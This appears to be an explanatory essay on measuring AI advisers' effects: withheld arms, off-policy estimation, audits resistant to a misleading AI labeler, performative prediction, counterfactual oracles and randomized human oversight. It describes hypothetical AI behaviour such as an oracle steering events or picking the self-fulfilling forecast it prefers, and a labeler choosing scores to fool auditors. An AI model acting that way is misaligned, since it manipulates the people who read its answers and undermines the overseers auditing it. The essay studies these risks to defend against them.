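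This condition considerably limits the case against holdouts. A log in which an app randomly chooses between messages A and B can show which message works better, but it contains no information about patients who receive neither. To estimate the no-advice outcome without relying on a model, the evaluator needs logged cases with no advice, chosen at random with a known probability. These cases are a withheld arm, even if nobody planned them as one. Some patients must therefore still go without advice, although reusing a log can avoid a second experiment and a good outcome model can reduce the number of patients affected.

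Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. People often choose which model to use, and the reasons for their choice can affect how they judge the result. Someone who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models is enough to estimate how good each one is, if researchers can also rerun the models on stored prompts. Their proof covers only single exchanges, not longer conversations. A log of people's own choices can reduce the error of the estimate, but even a very large log can't replace the experiment.

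A test of this approach used news summaries by 20 candidate models, with simulated users. Each method recommended a model for each article, and the test measured how far that model's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized ratings, the average shortfall was 0.0170. Adding a log of 2,000 self-selected cases reduced it to 0.0128. With 200 randomized ratings and no log, the shortfall was 0.0121, slightly better than the best method that used the log.

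The log by itself also scored 0.0128 in these tests, so self-selection did little harm there. This favors ordinary logs, but Jin and Syrgkanis knew it only because they had built the benchmark and could look up the right answers.

### When the weights become too large

Each withheld case is weighted by 1/ε, where ε is the withholding rate, so when ε is small, a few lucky or unlucky cases can dominate the result, as they did in Stripe's figures.

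The effective sample size measures how much usable data remains after weighting:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a log has 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 (1%) received no advice. When estimating the no-advice outcome, those 1,000 cases have a weight of 100 each and the rest have a weight of zero. The effective sample size is 100,000²/(1,000 × 100²), or 1,000, which equals the number of withheld cases. For this estimate, the log therefore provides no more information than a holdout of 1,000 people would, apart from what an outcome model can add.

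Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A thousand cases with a weight of 1 and a single case with a weight of 1,000 have an effective sample size of about 4. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is less than 1% of the log, a rule from the statistician Owen. The rule is sensible when a few cases have most of the total weight, but it seems too strict for a plain holdout, where all the weights are equal. A company that withholds advice in 0.1% of 100 million cases would have to reject its estimate, even though it has 100,000 good observations.

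Randomly withholding advice at each decision yields too little data to answer questions about a long series of decisions. Suppose an AI adviser helps a patient ten times, and each time the system independently withholds the advice with probability 5%. The probability that the patient goes through all ten decisions without advice is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If everyone on Earth went through the series a thousand times, the log would probably contain at most one complete run without advice.

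The solution is to randomize once per patient. If the system withholds all ten pieces of advice from a random 5% of patients, a log of 10,000 patients will contain about 500 who received none of the advice, each with a weight of 20. If one patient's treatment affects the next patient's, the system can randomize by clinician, as in the Nairobi trials, or by clinic or week. Withholding individual pieces of advice still makes sense for narrower questions, such as what happens when a patient's doctor receives every alert but one.

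The same multiplication can happen within a single decision. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) presents a log of 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo, which had randomized the products in each banner and recorded the propensities. Criteo could do this because choosing a banner's products at random does much less harm than randomizing web search results. Each banner shows one to six products, and its propensity is calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each position.

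| Products in the banner | Banners shown (estimated) | Average of 1/propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 million | 12 |
| 2 | 339 million | 329 |
| 3 | 215 million | 18,700 |
| 4 | 61 million | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 27 million | 26 million |
| 6 | 130 million | 3.5 billion |

(The banners shown add up to more than 103 million because the published log keeps only a tenth of the banners that nobody clicked.)

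The expected average of 1/propensity equals the number of possible actions, because each action contributes its propensity times 1/propensity, which is 1. A six-product banner can be filled in billions of ways, far more than Criteo showed, so most possible banners never appear in the log.

A simple check for this problem is to average the weights for a new policy, which should come to about 1 if the log is adequate and the propensities are correct. Lefortier and colleagues tried this with a policy that picks products uniformly at random. The average weight was 0.982 for banners with one product and 0.931 for banners with two, and both 99% confidence intervals excluded 1. The banners that should have had the largest weights were too rare to appear often enough in the log. With three or more products, the intervals became so unreliable that they compared learning algorithms only on banners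 with one product. They also warn that the self-normalized estimator can fail catastrophically in such conditions, because it divides by a total weight that is too small.

### Free text

A language model has far more possible replies than Criteo has banners. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences between two models accumulate. If a new model gives each token of a 200-token reply 0.9 times the probability that the old model gave it, the reply's weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. Most logged replies then have almost no weight, and a very rare one has an enormous weight.

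*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) explains that as the number of actions grows, the log covers each one less well. Outcome models then have to extrapolate further and become more biased, while inverse-propensity weights become more variable. When the goal is to find a good policy, the difficulty of optimizing the standard estimators can matter even more than this bias and variance. On datasets with up to a million actions, Aouali got better policies from simpler objectives that are easier to optimize but don't aim to estimate a policy's value accurately. These objectives help a company that wants better recommendations, but they don't help an evaluator measure how well an existing adviser works.

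Most recent methods for text avoid comparing exact replies. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action and uses the similarity between generated sentences to learn more from each logged response. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) turns each prompt and reply into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method starts with human-rated replies from an older model and unrated replies from a new one. It weights the rated replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. It then corrects AI judges' scores for the new replies using the judges' weighted errors on the rated ones.

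Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. They used ratings of different models' replies to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4 to a pool of other models. Inverse-propensity weighting was off by 41 percentage points on average, a doubly robust estimator by 9 and the new method by 5. A much larger AI judge used alone was off by 15. The 41-point error may exaggerate the weakness of weighting, because the models' true probabilities were unavailable and a classifier had to estimate the weights. With a cruder measure of similarity, the doubly robust estimator did slightly better than the new method in one of four comparisons. The new method also needs the models' replies to overlap in meaning, though not in exact wording.

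AI agents that take many steps combine the problems of text with those of long sequences. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the weights by learning a simulator from logged runs and running the new agent inside it, so the estimate is only as good as the simulator. If the log contains only people who received advice, the simulator has no data on what they do without it.

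The number of replies a model could give doesn't make the no-advice outcome harder to estimate, because showing no reply is a single action whose propensity the company sets. If a chatbot stays silent in a random 5% of cases, each of those cases has a weight of 20, even though every individual reply is extremely unlikely. The huge set of possible texts is a serious obstacle to comparing advisers from old logs, but it doesn't affect withholding. This is a good reason to keep a small withheld arm for systems that produce free text.

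### Correcting predictions with a random sample of true labels

The doubly robust idea also works for auditing an AI that labels data. The AI labels everything, people label a random sample, and the auditor uses the AI's errors on that sample to correct the total.

Suppose an AI labels 10,000 online comments and calls 2,200 of them toxic. Human raters then label a random 5%, or 500 comments. The AI has called 110 of these toxic, but the raters call only 40 toxic. The AI's net error in the sample is 70 comments too many, and each sampled comment stands for 20, so the corrected total is 2,200 − 70 × 20 = 800. In general:

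total = sum of all predictions + sum over sampled items of (true label − prediction)/π

where π is the item's probability of being in the sample.

Yue and Vance (2026) show in *"You" Is Not Toxic* why such an audit can be necessary. They had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already labeled. Haiku often mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels. The textbook correction, which measures a labeler's overall error rates and adjusts for them, made the false trend more than twice as steep.

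The audit method uses the AI's scores to decide which comments human raters label. It starts with a small pilot sample, then collects labels in four waves. In each wave, a comment is more likely to be chosen if it strongly influences the trend and its label is hard to predict. This is efficient, but it seems to give the AI dangerous control over its own audit.

Yue and Vance prove that this control can't bias the result. Even a labeler that knows every true label and picks its scores to mislead the auditors can only increase the number of human labels they need. The proof uses the same cancellation as before. A misleading score can lower the probability π that an item enters the sample, but a sampled item's error is multiplied by 1/π. The item's expected correction therefore equals its error, whatever the AI predicted.

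The efficiency loss is also limited. The method draws at least a tenth of each wave uniformly at random, so every comment has at least a tenth of the chance of selection it would have in a fully uniform sample. The variance is therefore at most about ten times that of a uniform sample with the same prediction model, and matching that sample's precision would take roughly ten times as many labels in the worst case.

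The theorem requires that the auditors know every item's sampling probability and that none of these probabilities is zero. The AI's scores may depend on the true labels, but not on the random draw that selects the sample. The prediction model and the sampling probabilities in each wave may use only labels collected in earlier waves. If people label the comments during the audit, their judgments must depend only on the comment, so they can't see the AI's answer first. The theorem covers totals and quantities calculated by adding and subtracting totals, such as the trend with depth, but estimates of ratios can have a small bias.

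The proof also doesn't guarantee the margins of error, which rely on an approximation. Yue and Vance tested these by simulation, using several deliberately bad labelers. One gave the correct label for comments near the top of a thread and the opposite label for deeper ones. Across all the bad labelers, the audit's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and at least 91% of the time in every setting. With a standard method that samples comments uniformly, that rate fell as low as 80%. In the main dataset, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 weren't enough to distinguish the true slight fall from no trend.

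The same arithmetic applies to advice if withholding an output replaces buying a human label. The AI predicts the no-advice outcome in every case, the system withholds its advice in a random few, and the evaluator uses the prediction errors in those cases to correct the average prediction. Even if the AI could predict every outcome exactly and chose its stated predictions to look accurate, it could make the estimate noisier but couldn't bias it, as long as it committed to those predictions before the random draw and couldn't foresee which cases would be drawn.

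The theorem assumes that the AI can't change the true labels. That holds for comments on a news site, which get the same human label whatever the AI does. But an adviser can affect outcomes, possibly even in cases where its advice was withheld. If its influence reaches those cases, the assumption is false, and no choice of sampling probabilities can correct for that.

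## The case for predictions that stay true once published

Withholding outputs and reweighting logs are both ways to estimate what would happen without the AI's advice. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to estimate, because the forecast will be public and people need one that stays accurate after it is published.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues for predictions that stay true once published in the case of oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose someone asks an oracle how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer. If the event depends on what people believe, reading the answer can change how likely it is, and the prediction may no longer be correct. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so its influence is not a fault to remove. Perdomo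 (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, agrees and gives the example that people predict illness in order to prevent it.

Perdomo traces the worry that no public forecast can be right to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions can make them false. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast can exist. For a single probability, a graph shows why. Plot the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, so that the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below zero, and ends on or below it, because none exceeds 100%. If small changes in the announcement have only small effects, the curve is unbroken and must meet the diagonal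 somewhere, and the announcement at that point comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that the argument needs no other assumption.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a theory of machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use the model, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

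PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that θ_PS produced:

θ_PS minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The data change with each candidate model in the first condition but stay fixed in the second, as they do when a team retrains a model on last year's records. A stable model is one that does not change when retrained.

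Suppose a school tells a group of similar students how likely they are to pass an exam. If it tells them nothing, 70% pass. A prediction above 50% encourages them, and each extra point adds 0.2 points to the pass rate, so a published prediction r leads to a pass rate of 0.6 + 0.2r. With squared error as the loss, three predictions compare as follows:

| Published prediction | Share who pass | Average squared error |
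|---|---|---|
| 70% (no-advice outcome) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal prediction is more than six points too high, but it still has the lowest error because it moves the pass rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Minimizing performative risk therefore rewards a system for steering people.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the school example generalizes. They study scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast can't affect the event. They prove, under mild assumptions, that when a forecast can affect the event, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate once published, except possibly at 0% or 100%. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

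Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, nevertheless prefer to minimize performative risk directly, because a stable model can have a much higher risk than the best available model. This makes sense if the loss measures something people care about, such as how many students fail. If it measures only forecasting error, performative risk may be low just because the system has made people more predictable.

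### When retraining settles

If the school starts with a prediction of 70% and refits it each year, it will publish 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%. The distance from 75% shrinks to a fifth each time, because a one-point change in the prediction moves the pass rate by a fifth of a point. If it moved the pass rate by more than one point, the distance would grow.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let s be the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and let β measure how quickly its slope can change when the data or parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

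s < γ/β

Strong curvature helps because it keeps the best-fitting model from moving much when the data shift. For squared error in the school example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is s < 1, which holds because s is 0.2. The theorem assumes that each refit has unlimited data. If any one of the theorem's conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge.

Many real decisions break the condition because they use a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that provide extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Suppose a school tutors a class if it predicts that 50% or fewer will graduate, and that 80% of students graduate with tutoring and 40% without it. If the school predicts 40%, it tutors the class and 80% graduate. If it then predicts 80% for the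 next class, it doesn't tutor them and 40% graduate. No single prediction is stable, and a school that refits on the latest class alone will alternate between predicting 40% and 80% forever.

Even where a stable model exists, it may be too hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when people's response is only slightly too strong for the convergence theorem to apply, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

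### Choosing among several models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the school draw a model at random from a collection. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

They show how to build a stable mixture with any no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss is eventually about as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The school runs the method for many rounds and uses each round's model on real students. Afterwards it draws at random from all the models it has used. Apart from sampling noise, the mixture's loss on its own data equals the average loss over the rounds. Stability requires a limit on how far any fixed model could have beaten that average, and the no-regret guarantee provides it. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

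Refitting on all past classes, not just the latest, is a no-regret method for squared error. If 40% of an untutored first class graduated, the tutoring school predicts 40%, 60%, 53%, 50%, 56%, 53%, 51% and 50%, and its later predictions settle toward 50%. In the long run the school tutors about a quarter of its classes and half of all students graduate, so the mixture is stable.

This accuracy is odd because no class has a graduation rate of 50%. The rate is 80% when the prediction is 50%, and 40% when it is 51%. Three quarters of the classes go without tutoring that would have doubled their graduation rate. The mixture ends the cycle of retraining, but a student would learn very little from its prediction.

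The method also requires the school to put many models into use. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remark that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but launch only a few dozen models a year. The number of deployments needed depends on the gap, which is the amount by which the best single model would beat the mixture on the mixture's own data. For general convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, without separate valleys), the no-regret method needs roughly 1/gap² deployments, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. The second paper's method needs roughly d × log(1/gap), where d is the number of parameters, so each tenfold reduction in the gap adds the same number of deployments.

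The new method needs fewer deployments because it gets more information from each one. The data from a deployed model show which direction of change in its parameters would lower its loss, which rules out a large part of the remaining parameter range. A final calculation assigns a probability to each model tried, producing a mixture of models. If people's response is weak enough for ordinary retraining to converge, the developers can average the mixture's parameters to get a single stable model.

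Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when the gap must be smaller than 1/d. This is manageable for a risk score with ten variables, but a model with a million parameters would need on the order of a million deployments to reach a gap that small. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Farina and Perdomo show that for one non-convex loss, every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4.

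### What retraining preserves

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what retraining converges to when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a platform shows videos with high predicted watch times more prominently, so each predicted minute adds b minutes of viewing. A video's average watch time is then s + b × f, where f is the predicted watch time and s reflects the video's own quality, which doesn't depend on the model. If b is below 1, retraining converges to predicting s/(1 − b).

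Suppose video A has an s of 1 minute, video B has an s of half a minute, and b is 0.9. The stable predictions are 10 minutes for A and 5 for B, which are ten times what the videos would get on their own but in the right order. Retraining reaches these predictions even if the platform starts by predicting 0 minutes for A and 20 for B, with A overtaking B after 16 retrainings. If b is above 1, the predictions grow without limit unless there is a large enough penalty on high predictions. With such a penalty, retraining converges to figures that depend on the penalty, but the order is still right. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

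The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if influence is equally strong for all videos. Hardt also gives the formula for influence that varies between videos, and under it the order can reverse. If b is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the stable predictions are 2 minutes for A and 5 for B, although A is the better video.

The same theory offers a way to estimate the no-advice outcome without withholding anything. If successive predictions for A are 0, 1 and 1.9 minutes, the second change is 0.9 times the first, so b is 0.9 and s is 1 minute. Unlike withholding, this method assumes that influence is linear, that predicting zero has the same effect as making no prediction, and that viewers' tastes and responses stay the same between retrainings. Hardt shows that the calculation can fail if they change.

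### Several forecasts that would all come true

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the announced probability, the actual probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts would come true. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would also earn equal scores under the usual squared-error rule, so accuracy can't decide between them. But the bank would probably survive one and probably be ruined by the other, so whatever does decide has power over the bank.

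Retraining doesn't make the choice neutral, because the bank's final risk depends on the starting forecast. A starting forecast of 50% leads to an actual risk of 47.6%, and repeated correction lowers the forecast to 10%. A starting forecast of 70% leads to an actual risk of 71.8%, and repeated correction raises the forecast to 90%.

Some stable forecasts are also nearly useless. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, within a wide range of groups, however people respond. But such predictions may explain none of the differences between outcomes, and may even have the highest possible performative risk. In an extreme case, outcomes would occur at exactly the rate the system announced. A system that told everyone 50% would then be perfectly calibrated even though each outcome was a coin toss, while one that announced 100% would be right every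 time.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig worries that a capable oracle could learn to choose the self-fulfilling answer whose consequences it prefers. The proposed remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that the oracle has nothing to choose.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would be accurate once published, but 80% is unstable because a slightly different answer would move the chance away from 80%. If the oracle doesn't answer, the chance is 40%.

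The rule starts from that 40%. The oracle estimates what would happen if it reported 40%, and adds the result to the set. It then does the same for every selection of the numbers collected so far, and continues until nothing new appears. Write f(C′) for the probability that results when people act on the set C′, with the empty set standing for no answer. The oracle reports the smallest set C for which

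C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Readers can then narrow the answer however they like, and the probability that results will still be in the set.

The result is simpler if the oracle can report only intervals, announcing a higher number never lowers the chance of success, and the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to its individual numbers. The interval then runs from the no-answer probability to the stable prediction that repeated questioning would reach. For the founder, the interval is 10% to 40%. It excludes the answers of 80% and 90% because repeated questioning settles at 40%, below the tipping point at 80%.

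A second version of the rule includes every stable answer. In Heitzig's calculation it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which treats all the possibilities alike but gives the founder little information. Somebody must still choose between the versions, but they can do so openly before anyone asks a question. A more serious problem, which Heitzig lists as unsolved, is how to estimate the effect of answers the oracle never gives, since only the published answer has an outcome to check. The rule also depends on knowing what happens when the oracle gives no answer, and a withheld arm is a good way to find out.

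### When a true forecast misleads a doctor

A forecast can lead to bad decisions even if it is the only stable one. In the earlier refitting example, the score settled at 28% for patients whose untreated risk was 50%. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, using a patient whose untreated risk of a blood clot is 50% but whose stable score might be 30%. Another patient, whose risk is 30% and whom no drug can help, would get the same score, so doctors couldn't tell from it which of the two to treat.

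Supporters of stable predictions can fairly reply that a withheld arm doesn't show how a published forecast performs. If the exam school tests its 70% prediction on students who never saw it, the prediction looks perfect, but 74% of the students who did see it pass. The school can learn this from the students outside the withheld arm, but only for predictions it has published. And some forecasts can't have a withheld arm. The newspaper can't hide its forecast from a random 5% of depositors to find out whether the bank would have failed without it, because there is only one bank.

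### Which decisions need which target

A doctor deciding who needs extra treatment should know what would happen without the AI's advice, because that shows which patients are in danger under ordinary care. A ward manager planning beds needs to know what will happen with the advice. If ten patients each have a 50% risk of an emergency and treatment will cut that risk to 10%, the manager should expect one emergency rather than five. A hospital can meet both needs by withholding the AI's score from a few patients, which lets it measure both outcomes at once.

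A traveller using a public traffic forecast mostly needs it to be right after other drivers have reacted to it, so it makes sense to aim for a prediction that stays true once published. A video platform may only need to rank videos correctly, and retraining can achieve that if the predictions influence all videos to a similar degree.

When any of several forecasts would come true if published, as with the bank, people have to judge which result is better. Fybish and Susnjak cite Khosrowi's warning that letting values shape a model this way can undermine its credibility. But a forecaster who ignores the consequences still publishes one of the three numbers, and the bank's depositors still react to it.

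## The case for hiding an oracle's answers at random

Heitzig's rule gives an oracle no choice of forecast, so it cannot pick the self-fulfilling one it prefers. An older design, the counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017, lets the oracle give any answer but removes the reward for steering events. A random draw hides some of the answers from everyone, and the oracle is rewarded only for those.

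Stripe also exempts a few randomly chosen payments from its model, to measure the model and train its replacement. Hiding an oracle's answers serves those purposes too, but it also shapes what the oracle learns to aim for. If training rewards only accuracy in hidden cases, it doesn't reward the oracle for influencing the people who read its other answers.

### Why honest scoring is not enough

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an example much like the bank run, where a respected oracle causes a company's bankruptcy by predicting it. The answer would then be accurate and the oracle would get its full reward, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out about a similar case in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*.

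The standard way to reward forecasters is a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least 1952.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her employer pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. If she announces 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she announces 100%, she can expect 0.70, so the rule encourages her to exaggerate. A squared-error penalty corrects this. If she announces a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't. Her expected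 penalty is 0.21 if she announces 70%, which is the minimum, and 0.30 if she announces 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, technicalities aside, every proper rule comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function. For a yes-or-no event, this function is a curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1. When the forecaster announces p, the line that touches the curve at p sets her payment. She gets the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, her expected payment is the line's height at q. The line never rises above the curve, so the most she can expect is G(q), which she gets by announcing q. For squared error, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p).

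The same curve shows why the exam school could lower its error by moving the pass rate away from 50%. An honest forecaster expects a score of G(q). Because the curve is bowl-shaped and highest at its ends, a forecaster who can change q can expect a better score by pushing q towards 0% or 100%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns about this incentive to make outcomes more extreme.

A real system might not learn to exploit this. A model trained on old records can't change them, and Everitt and colleagues expect such a model to keep acting as if its answers have no effect, even after launch, when they do have one. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes several ways the problem could still arise. Developers might train many models and keep those that score best in use, or competition between companies might have the same effect. A model trained only on old records might also behave differently once it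 can tell that its predictions affect the outcome.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Each use of the oracle is a separate episode:

1. A user asks a question that a program will later be able to check, such as how much profit a company will make next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which the system stores where nobody can see it.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place.
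4. If there is no erasure, the user reads the answer and the oracle's reward is zero, however accurate the answer turns out to be.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. Once the outcome, F, is known, a program compares it with the stored answer and gives the oracle a score, S(F, o).

In symbols,

reward = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure:

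P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

(The E before the square brackets means expected value.) The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so P(E) is the same for every answer and doesn't affect which one is best. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest expected score in an erased episode.

If S is minus the squared error, the expected penalty in an erased episode has two parts:

E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²

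The variance measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the answer can't change it because nobody reads the answer. The other part is zero when o = E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer, so the oracle does best by reporting that value. If the question asks for a probability, any strictly proper scoring rule gives the same result.

An answer designed to manipulate its readers earns the oracle no extra reward. If people read the answer, the reward is zero even if they make it come true. If an erasure hides the answer, it can't persuade anyone, and the program scores it like any other forecast. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* calls the first case read mode and the second reward mode.

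### Forecasting the profits of fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast is hidden, a company earns its unadvised profit. When a forecast is published, it changes the result:

profit = 0.7 × unadvised profit + 0.6 × forecast

For a company with an unadvised profit of 6, three possible forecasts compare as follows:

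| Forecast | Profit if hidden | Profit if published | Error if hidden | Error if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no-advice outcome) | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 (stable) | 6 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The network learns to forecast 6. During training, its error on hidden episodes falls to zero, but its error on published ones does not. Every company with a published forecast earns 30% more than the forecast, because 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

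Someone who saw only the published episodes would think the network's forecast was too low. Retraining the network on those episodes would raise the forecast to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, the stable prediction. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it had raised the company's profit by 4.5.

The counterfactual reward makes 10.5 a bad answer. If 5% of episodes are erased, the oracle receives a penalty of 4.5² = 20.25 in each of them, or about 1.01 per question on average, and gets nothing for its accuracy in the other 95%. A forecast of 6 has no penalty.

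The error in published forecasts is intended, because the oracle is meant to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. An investor can use such a forecast to see what a company would earn without the publicity. When the forecast is a warning, the error may even be the goal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prove false once people act on them.

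Anyone who needs the actual profit still has to add the effect of publication. That is easy here because the formula is known and gives 7.8. In real life, people would have to estimate the effect from published episodes, so Heitzig's objection that the oracle describes the wrong world is stronger there.

The experiment confirms that training on hidden episodes produces the no-advice forecast. But it is weak evidence about manipulation, because a small network that outputs profit figures couldn't have written a persuasive message.

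The design also works without a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), the oracle predicts the next observation from a record of earlier observations and predictions. Whenever an erasure hides a prediction, the record gets a special note. Users can find out what would happen without advice by adding that note and asking what comes next. They can also ask without the note and compare the answers. For the company above, an ideal predictor would give 6 with the note and 10.5 without it, and the gap shows how much room there is for manipulation.

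### Erasures that happen only in a model

Actually erasing an answer leaves the person who asked the question without one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that avoids this problem by choosing its answers inside a model of the world in which users always see a blank screen. In the real world, users see every answer.

This oracle has to predict how people behave when its answer is hidden, but its records contain no such cases unless some answers are erased at random. The paper suggests that the oracle could instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, if they learned nothing from it about the current one. This might reduce the number of erasures needed, but someone would have to decide which answers were uninformative. For example, investors may learn a good deal about a company's competitors from its profit forecast.

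*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its output is deleted immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption is inconsistent with everything in the training data, any probability could appear valid. Actually deleting outputs occasionally would reduce that danger, because the assumption would sometimes be true.

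*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to remove the reward for steering. Developers train a predictor on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers may not influence that training. Developers also may not choose between versions of the model by how well they did after launch. If they later observe the effects of an answer, they may include them only as ordinary records in the dataset for a future training run. The predictor can still forecast what would happen if it published a certain answer, but training never rewards it for causing that result.

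This approach has an advantage over random hiding because users see every answer that passes a safety check. But once people rely on the predictor, most new records will come from a world its answers have influenced. A later version would have to infer from those records what would have happened without the answers, whereas hiding a few answers at random would show this directly.

### Human checks on a random few decisions

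Christiano independently arrived at a similar idea for supervising AI systems that make decisions. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an autonomous system, such as one that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Each time the system needs guidance, it has a very small chance, perhaps 0.001%, of consulting a person. It always predicts what the person would say if consulted, and uses that prediction to decide what to do.

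At that rate, a group of machines that makes a million decisions a day needs only about ten human judgments a day. A person can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and so can judge more carefully than someone who has to approve every action in real time.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep some chance that a person steps in. A person who does so only once a century may forget what the job involves, and the system needs examples to learn from, though a capable system may not need many. For example, someone who has heard a supervisor ask for care with some boxes can guess that the supervisor would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

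*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* contrasts the idea, which Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, with ordinary training. Developers normally train a model on data they have collected and labelled, then launch it. The model may do worse in use because the world has changed or because it relied on a coincidence in the training data. Under counterfactual oversight, people keep labelling a random sample of live cases, and the model keeps learning from them. Any case can be chosen for training, but only after the system has acted on it.

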